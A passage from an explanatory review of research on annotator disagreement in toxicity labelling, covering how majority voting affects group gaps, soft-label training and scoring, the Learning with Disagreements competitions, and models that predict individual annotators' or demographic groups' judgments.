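Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models on POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens's dataset, and tested how well they predicted the answers of unseen annotators. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on MACE's labels or the raw individual answers. Even majority labels often worked better than raw answers, which supports the view that voting removes noise. For offensiveness, no method did significantly better than another. The researchers suggest that demographic groups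 don't differ systematically on those comments, which fits Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of the same ratings.

### How voting changes the gap between groups

Voting can also change the demographic parity gap between two groups of texts. Suppose five annotators work independently, and each labels as toxic 55% of the texts about one group and 45% of the texts about another. Each annotator's gap is 0.10. After a majority vote, the rates are 59.3% and 40.7%, and the gap is about 0.19.

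Now suppose each annotator labels 10% of texts about one group toxic and 5% of texts about the other. Voting reduces these rates to 0.86% and 0.12%, so the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to about 0.7. But texts about the first group go from being twice as likely to be labelled toxic to about seven times as likely. Whether voting has made the labels fairer therefore depends on whether we measure the difference between the rates or their ratio.

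Both results occur because voting pushes rates away from 50%. Two rates on opposite sides of 50% move apart, while two low rates both move towards zero.

Singer and colleagues derived a limit on how large the gap can become:

gap after voting ≤ (0.4688 / √V) × sum of the annotators' individual gaps

To find V, we multiply each annotator's "toxic" rate by one minus that rate, add up the results for each group of texts, and take the smaller total. In the first example, V is 1.24 and the limit is 0.21, just above the actual gap of 0.19. In the second, V is 0.24 and the limit is 0.24, more than thirty times the actual gap.

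If all annotators lean the same way, the upper limit on the gap grows with the square root of their number. Singer and colleagues conclude from this that a vote among a small crowd accumulates bias instead of filtering it out. That conclusion is too strong, because the limit is only the largest the gap could be. In the second example, the same number of annotators all lean the same way, and their gap shrinks.

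The proof also treats annotators' answers as independent within each group of texts, which would mean that no text in a group is more obviously toxic than another. Without that assumption, the limit can fail. Suppose all annotators call the same 40% of the texts about group A toxic and none of the rest, while a random 40% of annotators call each text about group B toxic. Every annotator then labels 40% of each group's texts toxic, so the individual gaps and the limit are both zero. But a vote of five labels 40% of the texts about A toxic and only 32% of those about B, which creates a gap of 0.08 because abuse of group B is more ambiguous.

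### What happens with more annotators

Singer and colleagues' second result is more favourable to voting. If enough annotators are competent, the gap after voting approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This is because the two gaps can't differ by more than the sum of the vote's error rates in the two groups. If annotators are independently right 80% of the time in both groups, a vote of five is wrong on 5.8% of texts, so its gap is within 0.12 of the true one. With fifteen annotators, it is within 0.01.

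A majority vote can require a large share of competent annotators to be reliable. If the competent annotators are right at least 80% of the time and the others could be wrong every time, the competent ones must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd. If the competent ones are right only 60% of the time, they must make up more than 83%.

The result also holds only if each text has a true label. In the example with rates of 55% and 45%, as the crowd grows, the majority vote would end up labelling every text about the first group toxic and none about the second. This is correct if truth is whatever most people would say, but if the 45% also have a valid view, the final labels leave it out.

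Singer and colleagues report that simulated votes amplified bias when there were fewer than 15 annotators, but the simulation is weak evidence for this. Half the texts in each group were toxic, and annotators were as likely to label a toxic text non-toxic as the reverse. On average, each annotator therefore labelled half the texts in each group toxic, so there was no gap between groups for a vote to amplify. By symmetry, votes with an odd number of annotators also produce no gap on average. Any gap must come from chance or from votes with an even number of annotators, where the researchers counted ties as toxic.

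### Correcting the gap

The researchers built FairCrowd to reduce gaps. It adjusts labels after a vote or another aggregation method has estimated the probability that each text is toxic. Normally a text counts as toxic if that probability is at least 50%. FairCrowd raises this threshold for one group and lowers it for the other, just enough to bring the gap within a chosen limit while losing as little accuracy as possible.

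The smaller group's threshold moves further. If 10% of comments mention a group, the threshold for those comments moves nine times as far as the threshold for the rest. When several texts fall exactly on the threshold, FairCrowd may label them at random, so two comments about the same group with the same votes can get different labels. This result is harder to explain to the person who wrote the comment than a simple vote count.

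Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on two toxicity datasets:

- **Jigsaw.** They used 5,000 comments with a median of four labels each, and compared comments that mention a discriminated group with the rest. FairCrowd had higher F1 scores than an earlier method that flips labels until the gap is small enough, especially when the permitted gap was very small.
- **Measuring Hate Speech.** They compared comments that target a gender identity with the rest. Hateful comments were rare and the results varied more from one test sample to another. FairCrowd was competitive with the earlier method but not clearly better.

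FairCrowd took less than two seconds, while another competing method had not finished after 30 hours. These experiments show that FairCrowd can reduce a gap with a modest loss of accuracy, but not that voting had widened the gap. The gaps on Jigsaw were already small.

The Jigsaw test also showed that majority vote was more accurate than a method that weights annotators by their error rates, even though the researchers had calculated those rates from the true labels. They suggest that Jigsaw's annotators are reliable and that many label too few comments for anyone to estimate their error rates well. If the "true" labels were compiled from annotators' answers, as toxicity labels usually are, the comparison also favoured majority vote.

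### When a gap should exist

Reducing the demographic parity gap makes sense if the gap comes from annotators' prejudice. But some groups receive more abuse than others, and accurate labels will show a gap. Suppose 120 of 1,000 comments that mention Muslims are truly toxic, compared with 40 of 1,000 other comments. Accurate labels would have a gap of 0.08. To reduce it to 0.01, FairCrowd would have to mislabel at least 70 comments, by marking toxic comments that mention Muslims as non-toxic, marking harmless comments from the other group as toxic, or both.

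Singer and colleagues prove that an annotator can treat similar texts identically and still label texts about one group as toxic more often than texts about another. In their example, an annotator labels 80% of one kind of text and 20% of another kind as toxic, whichever group the text is about. The first kind makes up three-quarters of the texts about one group and a quarter of those about the other. The annotator therefore labels 65% of the texts about the first group and 35% of those about the second as toxic, a gap of 0.30.

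Annotators could also create a gap by mistaking a group's ordinary speech for abuse. Anyone correcting a gap first needs to read a sample of the comments behind it, preferably with people who know the group.

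## Can a model learn the spread of opinion instead of one answer?

A developer can train a classifier to predict the football tweet's soft label, 0.67, instead of the majority's answer. The soft label is the share of people who call the tweet sexist, so a prediction of 0.67 can be correct even if there is no right answer to whether the tweet is sexist. The Dawid–Skene model would instead estimate the probability that the tweet is truly sexist.

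### Training on vote shares

For the football tweet, soft-label training works like this:

1. Count the votes: four for "sexist" and two for "not sexist".
2. Divide by the number of annotators to get the soft label, 0.67 and 0.33.
3. Have the model read the tweet and output *q*, its probability for "sexist".
4. Calculate the loss, a penalty that grows as *q* moves away from the soft label.
5. Adjust the model's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, then repeat with other texts.

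The usual loss is cross-entropy, with natural logarithms:

loss = −(0.67 × log *q* + 0.33 × log(1 − *q*))

| Model's output *q* | Cross-entropy, soft label | KL divergence, soft label | Cross-entropy, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as *q* approaches 1, but with the soft label, an output of 0.99 has a much higher loss than 0.50. KL divergence, another common loss, is cross-entropy minus 0.64, the part that comes from the annotators' disagreement. The model's output doesn't affect that part, so the two losses train the model in the same way.

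A developer could also skip step 2 and show the model the tweet six times, labelled "sexist" four times and "not sexist" twice. The average loss would be exactly the same, so it is unsurprising that soft labels and separate labels both did well in a 2025 comparison by Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* tested 14 training methods on six datasets, and one of these two was usually the best.

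Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, brought the technique from image recognition to language tasks. They also tried a different second step, softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each vote count before dividing. This gives every label some probability, even one nobody chose. In two of their three datasets, no annotator had picked the correct label for 11% of items, and softmax worked better on both. In the third, which had about 51 annotations per image, plain vote shares worked better.

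Identifying parts of speech and naming what a photo shows have right answers. Softmax suits toxicity less well because it exaggerates majorities, and it does so more as the number of annotators grows. When annotators split two to one, the majority's share of the votes is 0.67, but softmax turns it into 0.73 with three annotators and 0.88 with six.

### The target is uncertain too

If the six annotators were a random sample of the public, the standard error of their 0.67 is:

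√(0.67 × 0.33 / 6) = 0.19

The 95% confidence interval for the share of the public who would find the tweet sexist runs from about 0.30 to 0.90, so most people might not find it sexist. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 89 annotators.

Training can cope with some of this noise. The share of annotators who call a tweet toxic will be too high for some tweets and too low for others, and these errors partly cancel over thousands of similar tweets. But the noise limits how well any model can score. If 60% of the public finds a text toxic, the share among five random annotators will differ from 0.6 by 0.17 on average, so a model that correctly predicts 0.6 will appear to be wrong by that much.

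### Scoring a predicted distribution

Researchers have often used cross-entropy both to train models and to score them afterwards. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that Giulia Rizzi and others found in 2024 that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties. Rizzi's team had pointed out in 2023 that scores from different datasets aren't comparable, because the lowest possible score depends on how much the annotators disagreed.

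Cross-entropy is also asymmetric. Outputs of 0.37 and 0.97 are equally far from the football tweet's 0.67, but 0.37 has the lower loss (0.82 versus 1.19), even though it gets the majority wrong.

Rizzi and others preferred the Manhattan distance for yes-or-no tasks. It adds up the gaps between predicted and actual shares across all labels, so both outputs score 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, and a perfect prediction scores zero. Kurniawan and colleagues propose "soft accuracy", the proportion of the annotators' distribution that a model predicts correctly, which equals one minus half the Manhattan distance. Of the measures they tested, it matched people's preferences best, though only modestly.

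Manhattan distance has its own flaw when there are few annotators. Suppose 90% of the public finds a text toxic and five random people label it. A model that predicts the true share, 0.9, will have an average distance of 0.24 from their labels. An overconfident model that predicts 1.0 will do better, averaging 0.20, because all five annotators usually agree. With cross-entropy, the true share always has the best expected score, so switching from it to Manhattan distance removes one problem but adds this one.

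Neither measure accounts for the order of labels on a scale. Four people rated how sarcastic a plain "hi" was from 1 to 6, and answered 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that puts all its probability on 4 and a model that puts it all on 6 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, the worst possible. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted probability would have to move along the scale to match the votes. It is 2.25 for the first model and 4.25 for the second.

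A model can also be good at one aspect of disagreement and bad at another. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated parts, separately measures how far predictions are from the votes, whether the model is least certain about the most disputed tweets, and whether tweets scored 0.6 get about three votes in five. A model that gave every tweet the dataset's average vote share would do well on the third measure but couldn't identify the disputed ones.

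### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions in predicting annotators' answers without merging them first. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 edition, which used four datasets of abusive language and ranked teams by cross-entropy.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Unanimous texts | Best score | Baseline |
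|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit, 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit | 6 | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 |
| ArMIS, 943 Arabic tweets, labelled for sexism | 3 | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 |
| ConvAbuse, 4,050 conversations with chatbots | 2–8 | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 |
| MD-Agreement, 10,753 tweets on US politics and Covid-19 | 5 | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 |

The baseline makes these results look better than they were. It gave every text the most common label with full confidence, and cross-entropy is enormous whenever a fully confident prediction is wrong. Predicting 0.5 for every text would have scored 0.69. The published vote splits imply that a perfect system would have scored roughly 0.34 on MD-Agreement and 0.22 on ArMIS. The winners therefore closed about 60% of the gap between a constant 0.5 and a perfect system on MD-Agreement, and about half of it on ArMIS.

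The top two teams used soft losses, but so did some of the worst. None of the seven best teams published a full description of its system, so it's hard to say what made the difference. One team that ignored disagreement in training ranked six places lower on cross-entropy than on F1. When annotators were close to evenly split, the leading systems got the majority label wrong 46% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

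The four datasets in the 2025 edition cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another; none concerns toxicity or stereotypes. Teams could predict the distribution of answers, each annotator's answer, or both. The table gives the best scores for predicting distributions, where lower is better. The baseline is the most common distribution in the training data.

| Task | Answers | Distance | Best score | Baseline |
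|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, 7,036 exchanges | 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Irony, 18,778 exchanges in nine languages | yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Paraphrase, 500 pairs | −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? 500 pairs | three labels, more than one allowed | Manhattan, adapted | 0.233 | 0.595 |

The irony task is the closest in form to a toxicity task, and progress on it was modest. The winner's score of 0.422 means its predicted share was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Part of that error is unavoidable because most exchanges had only about five annotators.

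The three highest-ranked teams predicted how each annotator would answer and counted the predicted votes, rather than predicting distributions directly. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with recorded disagreement, then on the competition data, and then showed it as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible. On irony, though, a team that used no information about annotators and trained its models directly on the Manhattan distance tied for first place.

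The competition favoured methods that predict each annotator's answers, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A developer who wants to know how the public would react has no earlier answers from most people.

*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), the second-placed entry, found that language models predicted unanimity too often. In one exchange, a user recalls the days when people used silver rupees, and another asks how old they are. More than half of the annotators heard irony in the question, though it seems straightforward.

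### What soft labels change on hateful text

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) directly compared training on hard labels with training on soft labels, which the competitions did not do. They trained the same BERT model on each type of label from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal.

| | Hard labels | Soft labels |
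|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong, posts split between "hateful" and "offensive" | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that soft labels fail to recover accuracy on disputed posts, but they measured accuracy against the majority label, which they consider unreliable on those posts. If two-thirds of all readers would call a post hateful and the rest offensive, a model that always answered "hateful" would match the majority of three random annotators only 74% of the time.

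The drop in confidence is a benefit, but it's too small. When the soft-label model was wrong about posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", at most one annotator in three had chosen its answer. The model still gave those answers an average probability of 0.65.

Bazaid and Zubiaga found that soft labels barely changed the F1 scores of their fine-tuned models on Arabic sexism data. The soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models still couldn't reliably identify disputed comments.

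Suppose half of the comments labelled sexist got that label from all three annotators and half from only two, and a model can't tell the two kinds apart. After training on hard labels, it predicts 0.99 for all of them. After training on soft labels, it predicts 0.83, halfway between 1 and 0.67. Its error on disputed comments falls from 0.32 to 0.17, but its error on unanimous comments rises from 0.01 to 0.17, so the average error stays the same. Average cross-entropy, however, improves from 0.78 to 0.45. A researcher who reported only cross-entropy would see a large improvement, although the model had learned nothing about which comments divide people.

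Soft labels are most useful when a dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Xu, Theune and Braun, in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, tested them on tweets that anonymous annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. A BERT model trained on the distribution of labels for each tweet had a cross-entropy of 0.76 (lower is better). Combining several BERT models, each trained on a separate set of labels, gave 0.97. The same method with Llama 2 gave 1.24, worse than the 1.10 from treating all three labels as equally likely. On ConvAbuse, which had less training data but recorded who gave each label, the order reversed: 0.98 for soft labels, 0.68 for the combined BERT models and 0.62 for Llama 2.

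### Does a model's confidence follow human disagreement?

A classifier trained on only one merged label per text can still pick up some information about disagreement. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the merged labels of three toxicity datasets: the *Social Bias Frames* posts, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and MD-Agreement. They defined a model's confidence on a text as the average probability it gave the merged label over the course of training. Confidence was lower on texts that annotators disagreed about, with correlations of 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45 between confidence and agreement.

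The correlations show that the models had trouble learning the merged labels of disputed texts, but not that they were suitably uncertain about those texts. "Confidence" here is the probability a model gives to the merged label. If that label is "toxic" and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, its confidence counts as low, even though it gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95. The correlations are therefore compatible with the overconfident errors on HateXplain.

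Large language models can also state their confidence in words. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to match this stated confidence to the annotators' votes. Each model had to give a label, a reason that mentioned why people might disagree, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. If four of five annotators call a tweet offensive, the ideal answer is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.8.

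The DPUA method has two phases. In the first, the model imitates example answers with reasons written by GPT-4o. The label counts three times as much for a unanimous tweet as for one split three to two, while the reason counts five times as much for the split tweet. In the second phase, the model writes several answers to each tweet and gets one reward that rises as its confidence nears the annotators' vote share, and another that depends on how well its reason matches GPT-4o's, as judged by a smaller model.

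The table shows results for Qwen-3, a model with eight billion parameters, on 3,057 tweets from MD-Agreement.

| Training | Accuracy | Average error in predicted share | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| Hard labels only | 81.7% | 0.196 | 0.63 |
| Labels, reasons and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 | 0.67 |
| DPUA | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.75 |

The other model, Llama 3.1, improved more, from an error of 0.240 with hard labels to 0.169 with DPUA. The hard-label models were at a disadvantage because they had to state a confidence without being trained to do so. Lu and colleagues didn't test a classifier trained directly on soft labels, so their results can't show whether DPUA beats that simpler method.

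The skill transferred only partly between tasks. After DPUA training on sarcasm, Qwen-3 had an error of 0.228 on the offensive tweets, lower than without training. But the simpler training with reasons and confidence did equally well, and DPUA's correlation with the votes was 0.53, lower than the untrained model's.

### How many dissent, but not who

Even a perfectly predicted distribution of labels doesn't show which annotators chose each label. Suppose 30% of annotators call each of two posts toxic. The first contains a coded insult, and the 30% are members of the group it targets. The second is a gay couple's wedding announcement, and the 30% are people who object to gay couples. Both posts have a soft label of 0.30, so a moderator who removes posts above a fixed threshold will remove both or neither. Recruiting more annotators would make the 0.30 more precise but would still not distinguish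 the posts.

In HS-Brexit, three of the six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK and the other three were a control group. Whenever all three members of one group disagreed with all three of the other, the immigrants saw hate and the control group didn't. Each of those tweets has a soft label of 0.5, the same as if the three annotators who saw hate had come from both groups. The competition's organisers chose the hard label for such ties at random.

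A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each label, but not why they disagreed. A two-to-one vote gives the same soft label whether the annotators had different thresholds or one of them misread the post. HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Muhumuza and colleagues found that among pairs of annotators who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% agreed on more than half of the words that either had highlighted. That suggests different thresholds more than misreading, although a careless annotator could also highlight an obvious slur.

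One team in the 2023 competition, SafeWebUH, did tell its system which group each HS-Brexit annotator belonged to, and its predictions improved.

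## Can a model learn how each annotator or group would judge?

A developer can train an annotator model to predict who would call a post toxic, not just how many people would. If it works, it can tell apart posts with the same soft label, such as the coded insult and the wedding announcement.

### One output for each annotator

The obvious approach is to train a separate classifier on each person's labels, but someone who labelled 200 posts gives a classifier little to learn from. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, had annotators share most of one model instead. A shared encoder (BERT, in their case) turns a text *x* into 768 numbers, *h*(*x*), that represent its content. Each annotator *j* has a "head", a small final layer with its own weights *W*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, that turns those numbers into a predicted label:

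P(label from annotator *j* | *x*) = softmax(*W*ⱼ *h*(*x*) + *b*ⱼ)

Here the model applies softmax to the head's scores instead of to vote counts. The training loss includes only the annotators who labelled the text, so each label adjusts one person's head and the shared encoder. Because the encoder is shared, a head also benefits from posts that its own annotator never saw.

They tested this on the Gab dataset that Davani and colleagues later used to study stereotypes. The table gives F1 scores for hate speech.

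| Model | Against majority labels | Against individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not scored | 20.5 minutes |
| Separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| One final layer with an output for each annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 minutes |
| Separate head for each annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

The last three models predicted the majority label by predicting a label for each of the 18 annotators and taking a vote. The heads beat the model trained on majority labels by 2.2 points. But they also beat the single final layer by 2.6 points, even though the two designs can represent the same predictions for a yes-or-no label, so details of training can evidently shift scores by that much. The table doesn't score the majority-trained model against individual labels, so it can't show whether the heads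 predict individuals better than a model that predicts the majority's answer for everyone.

Compared with the model trained on majority labels, the heads produced fewer false positives but also detected less hate, with recall falling from 69% to 60%. They detected about 147 hateful posts that the majority model had missed, but lost about 434 that it had detected.

Each head also needs enough labels from its annotator. On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that 82 annotators labelled for emotions, heads did worse than majority-label training on four of six emotions. Some annotators gave fewer than 100 labels, and some heads had no positive examples of an emotion. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed the 29 least active annotators, heads did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

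The spread of predictions across the annotator heads matched real disagreement better than the confidence of the model trained on majority labels did. However, a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly from the text did about as well as the heads, so a moderator who only wants to flag disputed comments for review doesn't need a head for each annotator.

### From heads to profiles

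Crowdsourced datasets can have thousands of annotators with a few labels each. For these, researchers replaced heads with embeddings, short lists of numbers that the model learns for each person. Xu and Jurgens write the general form as:

P(label from annotator *j* | *x*) = softmax(φ(*h*(*x*), *e*ⱼ))

Here *e*ⱼ is the annotator's embedding, and φ is a network that combines this embedding with the text. All annotators share φ. Those who label alike can end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use what it learns from one annotator to predict another's labels.

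Gordon and colleagues' 2022 *Jury Learning* model combines embeddings for the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups to predict each annotator's vote. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, such as half women and half men, and the system draws jurors to match and combines their predicted votes.

Zhang and Çöltekin show how badly heads can do with sparse labels. Their annotators typically gave about 20 labels each. Heads had an F1 of 0.61 on hate speech and 0.54 on toxicity, while always predicting "yes" would have scored about 0.60 and 0.62. Their own model, which learns a profile from each annotator's demographics, scored 0.73 and 0.65.

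### Adding the group that a text is about

A Black annotator may judge a post about Black people differently from a post about Asian people, so an annotator model may need to know the target group too. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, 2023) includes the target group in its model. In general, such a model estimates P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *t*), where *y* is the label, *x* is the post, *a* describes the annotator and *t* is the target group.

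Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, object that Fleisig's method needs detailed personal data, which annotators may not want to share. In the version they used for comparison, a description of the annotator's group goes into the encoder along with the text. They argue that this makes the effects of the two groups hard to separate. Their own model, published in November 2026, needs only the annotator's group and the target group, and gives each its own components:

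1. The encoder turns the text into *h*(*x*).
2. The model adds a learned shift for the annotator's group and another for the target group: *z* = *h*(*x*) + *W*ₐ*e*ₐ + *W*ₜ*e*ₜ.
3. Two heads read *z*, one for the annotator's group and one for the target group, and the model adds their scores: P(*y* | *x*, *a*, *t*) = softmax(*g*ₐ(*z*) + *g*ₜ(*z*)).
4. In training, a Black annotator's label on a post about Asian people adjusts the components for Black annotators, the components for Asian targets and the shared layers. All other groups' components stay the same.

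A simpler design would have one head for every pairing of annotator group and target group. With seven groups on each side, that means 49 heads, compared with 14 in the additive design. Many would have little training data. For example, Asian annotators judging posts about Asian people account for only about 1% of the data. The additive model can still learn effects specific to a pairing, because the annotator group's head takes as input a *z* that already includes the target group's shift.

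Gupta and colleagues prepared the labels in two ways. Suppose two White annotators label a post toxic, a third White annotator labels it not toxic, and one Black annotator labels it toxic. The "across-groups" protocol merges the labels within each group, leaving one "toxic" label per group. The "across-and-within-groups" protocol keeps all four labels, so the model also learns from the disagreement among the White annotators.

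They tested the model on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, with Asian, Black, Latinx and White people as both annotators and targets. They compared it with the text-augmentation method based on Fleisig's and with their own earlier model, which uses the target's group but not the annotator's. Macro-F1 here is an average that weights each group equally, and recall is the share of toxic posts that a model identifies.

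| | New model, all labels | New model, one label per group | Text augmentation | Target group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Recall, Asian | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Recall, Black | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Recall, Latinx | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Recall, White | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

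The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest recall shrank because recall rose most where it had been lowest. Compared with the target-only model, recall rose by 21 points for posts about Asian people and 9 points for posts about Black people. The training did not explicitly reward a smaller gap. The new model still missed almost half of the toxic posts about Asian people.

Keeping every label changed recall only for White people. Each comment in this corpus has about three labels, and White annotators supplied three-quarters of all labels, so a comment would rarely have two Asian or two Latinx annotators whose disagreement the second protocol could preserve.

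### Whose labels count as correct

All these scores use only labels from members of the targeted group. A prediction about an anti-Asian post counts as correct if it matches an Asian annotator's label. This test makes sense if the aim is to predict whether a post would offend the people it is about.

It also puts the target-only model at a disadvantage. That model was trained on everyone's labels, most of them from White annotators, with no information that the test would use only the targeted group's labels. Its 0.49 therefore partly reflects disagreement between targets and outsiders, and it might do much better against majority votes. A fairer comparison would use the same model trained only on the targeted group's labels. If the new model still outperformed that baseline, its advantage would have to come from what it learned from other groups' labels.

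Matching annotators to targets also leaves few test cases. The published counts suggest that the test set has about 124 matching labels for Asian people and 140 for Latinx people, compared with about 1,565 for White people. If 40% of the Asian annotators' labels are "toxic", the recall of 0.53 is based on about 50 posts and has a standard error of about 0.07. The published margin of 0.01 covers only variation between training runs. The new model had higher recall than both comparison models for all four groups, so its lead is more certain than the exact size of the gap.

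A moderation system would also have to identify whom a post targets. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the human target labels with a detector's predictions, macro-F1 fell to 0.59 and the gap grew to 0.20. The comparison models still did worse, with macro-F1 of 0.49 and 0.45 and gaps of 0.25 and 0.30.

However, the detector mistook about one in eight posts about Asian, Black or Latinx people for posts about White people, and these mistakes made up 83% of its errors on the three groups. A system that relies on the targeted group's views would then apply White annotators' views to those posts, which the design is supposed to prevent.

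### Grouping people by how they label

Annotators of the same race often disagree, and people of different races often agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, therefore ignored identity and grouped annotators by their labels, which requires only an anonymous identifier for each person:

1. For each pair of annotators, calculate their agreement on the texts that both labelled, using Cohen's kappa if each text gets one label.
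2. Convert agreement into a distance, 1 − kappa.
3. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to put annotators who are close together into the same cluster. The number of clusters is usually three.
4. Take a majority vote within each cluster, so that each cluster has one label per text.
5. Train a model to predict each cluster's label, then take a vote of the predictions.

Clusters of annotators give the model more labels to learn from than single annotators do. Of the 11 people who labelled Nigerian Pidgin tweets for sentiment, one gave nearly 8,000 labels and another gave 676. The three clusters had 9,736, 1,266 and 8,208 training examples.

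The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages, but it clustered annotators in only 15. In the others, the same few people labelled every text, so it treated each person as a separate cluster. Six of the 15 concern hate speech. The table gives their average macro-F1, which here weights each label category equally.

| Design | One output per annotator | One output per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 62.3 | 70.4 |
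| One shared final layer | 60.3 | 73.6 |
| Separate heads on a shared encoder | 71.5 | 72.1 |

Clustering greatly improved the first two designs but barely changed separate heads, where each annotator's head already benefited from the other annotators' labels through the shared encoder.

Training on majority labels averaged 64.3, but that comparison is unreliable. On the Gab data, the majority-trained model scored 47.4, almost exactly the score for never answering "hate". It had probably failed to train properly, since Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' majority-trained model caught most of the hate in the same dataset. On two of the sentiment datasets, training on majority labels also scored about the same as always giving the most common label.

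Belay and colleagues scored every model against majority votes. If two clusters see no hate in a post and the third does, the third loses the final vote, and the annotators' majority label will usually match the other two. Their results show that clusters can help predict the majority's label, but not that the model represents the third cluster's view accurately. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a targeted group's label counts even if most annotators disagree with it. Because the two studies score models against different labels, their scores can't show whether it is better to group people by identity or by how they label.

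A cluster can bring together people who share values but not a race, or careless workers who answer "no" to everything. A new person has to label some texts before anyone can assign them to a cluster, whereas a model based on identity needs only the person's group to make a prediction.

### Which annotators do models predict badly?

Average accuracy can hide poor predictions for annotators who disagree with the majority. If only one annotator in six recognises a coded insult and labels it toxic, a model that predicts "not toxic" for all six is 83% accurate without having learned how that annotator judges.

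Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, looked for this pattern with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including several on toxicity and hate speech. The algorithms included annotator heads, methods from recommender systems and simple averages. None of them used demographic information. The researchers fitted this equation to the errors:

error for an annotator = average for that dataset and algorithm + 0.025 × *D* + 0.001 × *S* + γ × *C*

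The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual labels, divided by the square of the scale's range. *D* measures how often other annotators labeled the same texts differently from this annotator. *S* is the share of the dataset's texts that the annotator did not label, and *C* adjusts for how many of the annotator's labels are in the test data. *D*, *S* and *C* are in standard deviations from the dataset's average.

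The coefficient for disagreement is 0.025 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For an algorithm that gives yes-or-no answers, that means 2.5 more mistakes per 100 labels for each standard deviation of disagreement. The algorithm would make about ten more mistakes per 100 labels for someone two standard deviations above average than for someone two below. Removing any one family of algorithms made little difference, so the simple averages, which are bound to predict dissenters' labels poorly, don't explain the result.

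The coefficient for unlabelled texts was not significantly different from zero (−0.001 to 0.003). This doesn't necessarily contradict the trouble that heads had with sparse labels, because the equation compares annotators only with others in the same dataset. It can't show whether datasets with 20 labels per person are harder than datasets with thousands. It also gives more weight to people with more test labels, so it is least informative about the people who labelled least. Someone with few labels may also be easy to predict if they usually agree with everyone else.

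This suggests that an annotator model can train on every label and still work best for people with popular opinions. Collecting more labels from dissenters may not be enough to fix that, although Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't test this by adding or removing labels. They also measured minorities of opinion, which may not be demographic minorities.

The regression combines people who dissent for different reasons, and the meaning of the extra errors depends on the reason. No model can predict the labels of someone who answers at random, and failing to do so harms nobody. But the labels of someone who reliably notices a certain kind of insult should be predictable, so a model that gets them wrong has missed the knowledge that separate labels were meant to preserve.

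### Does it help to know an annotator's demographics?

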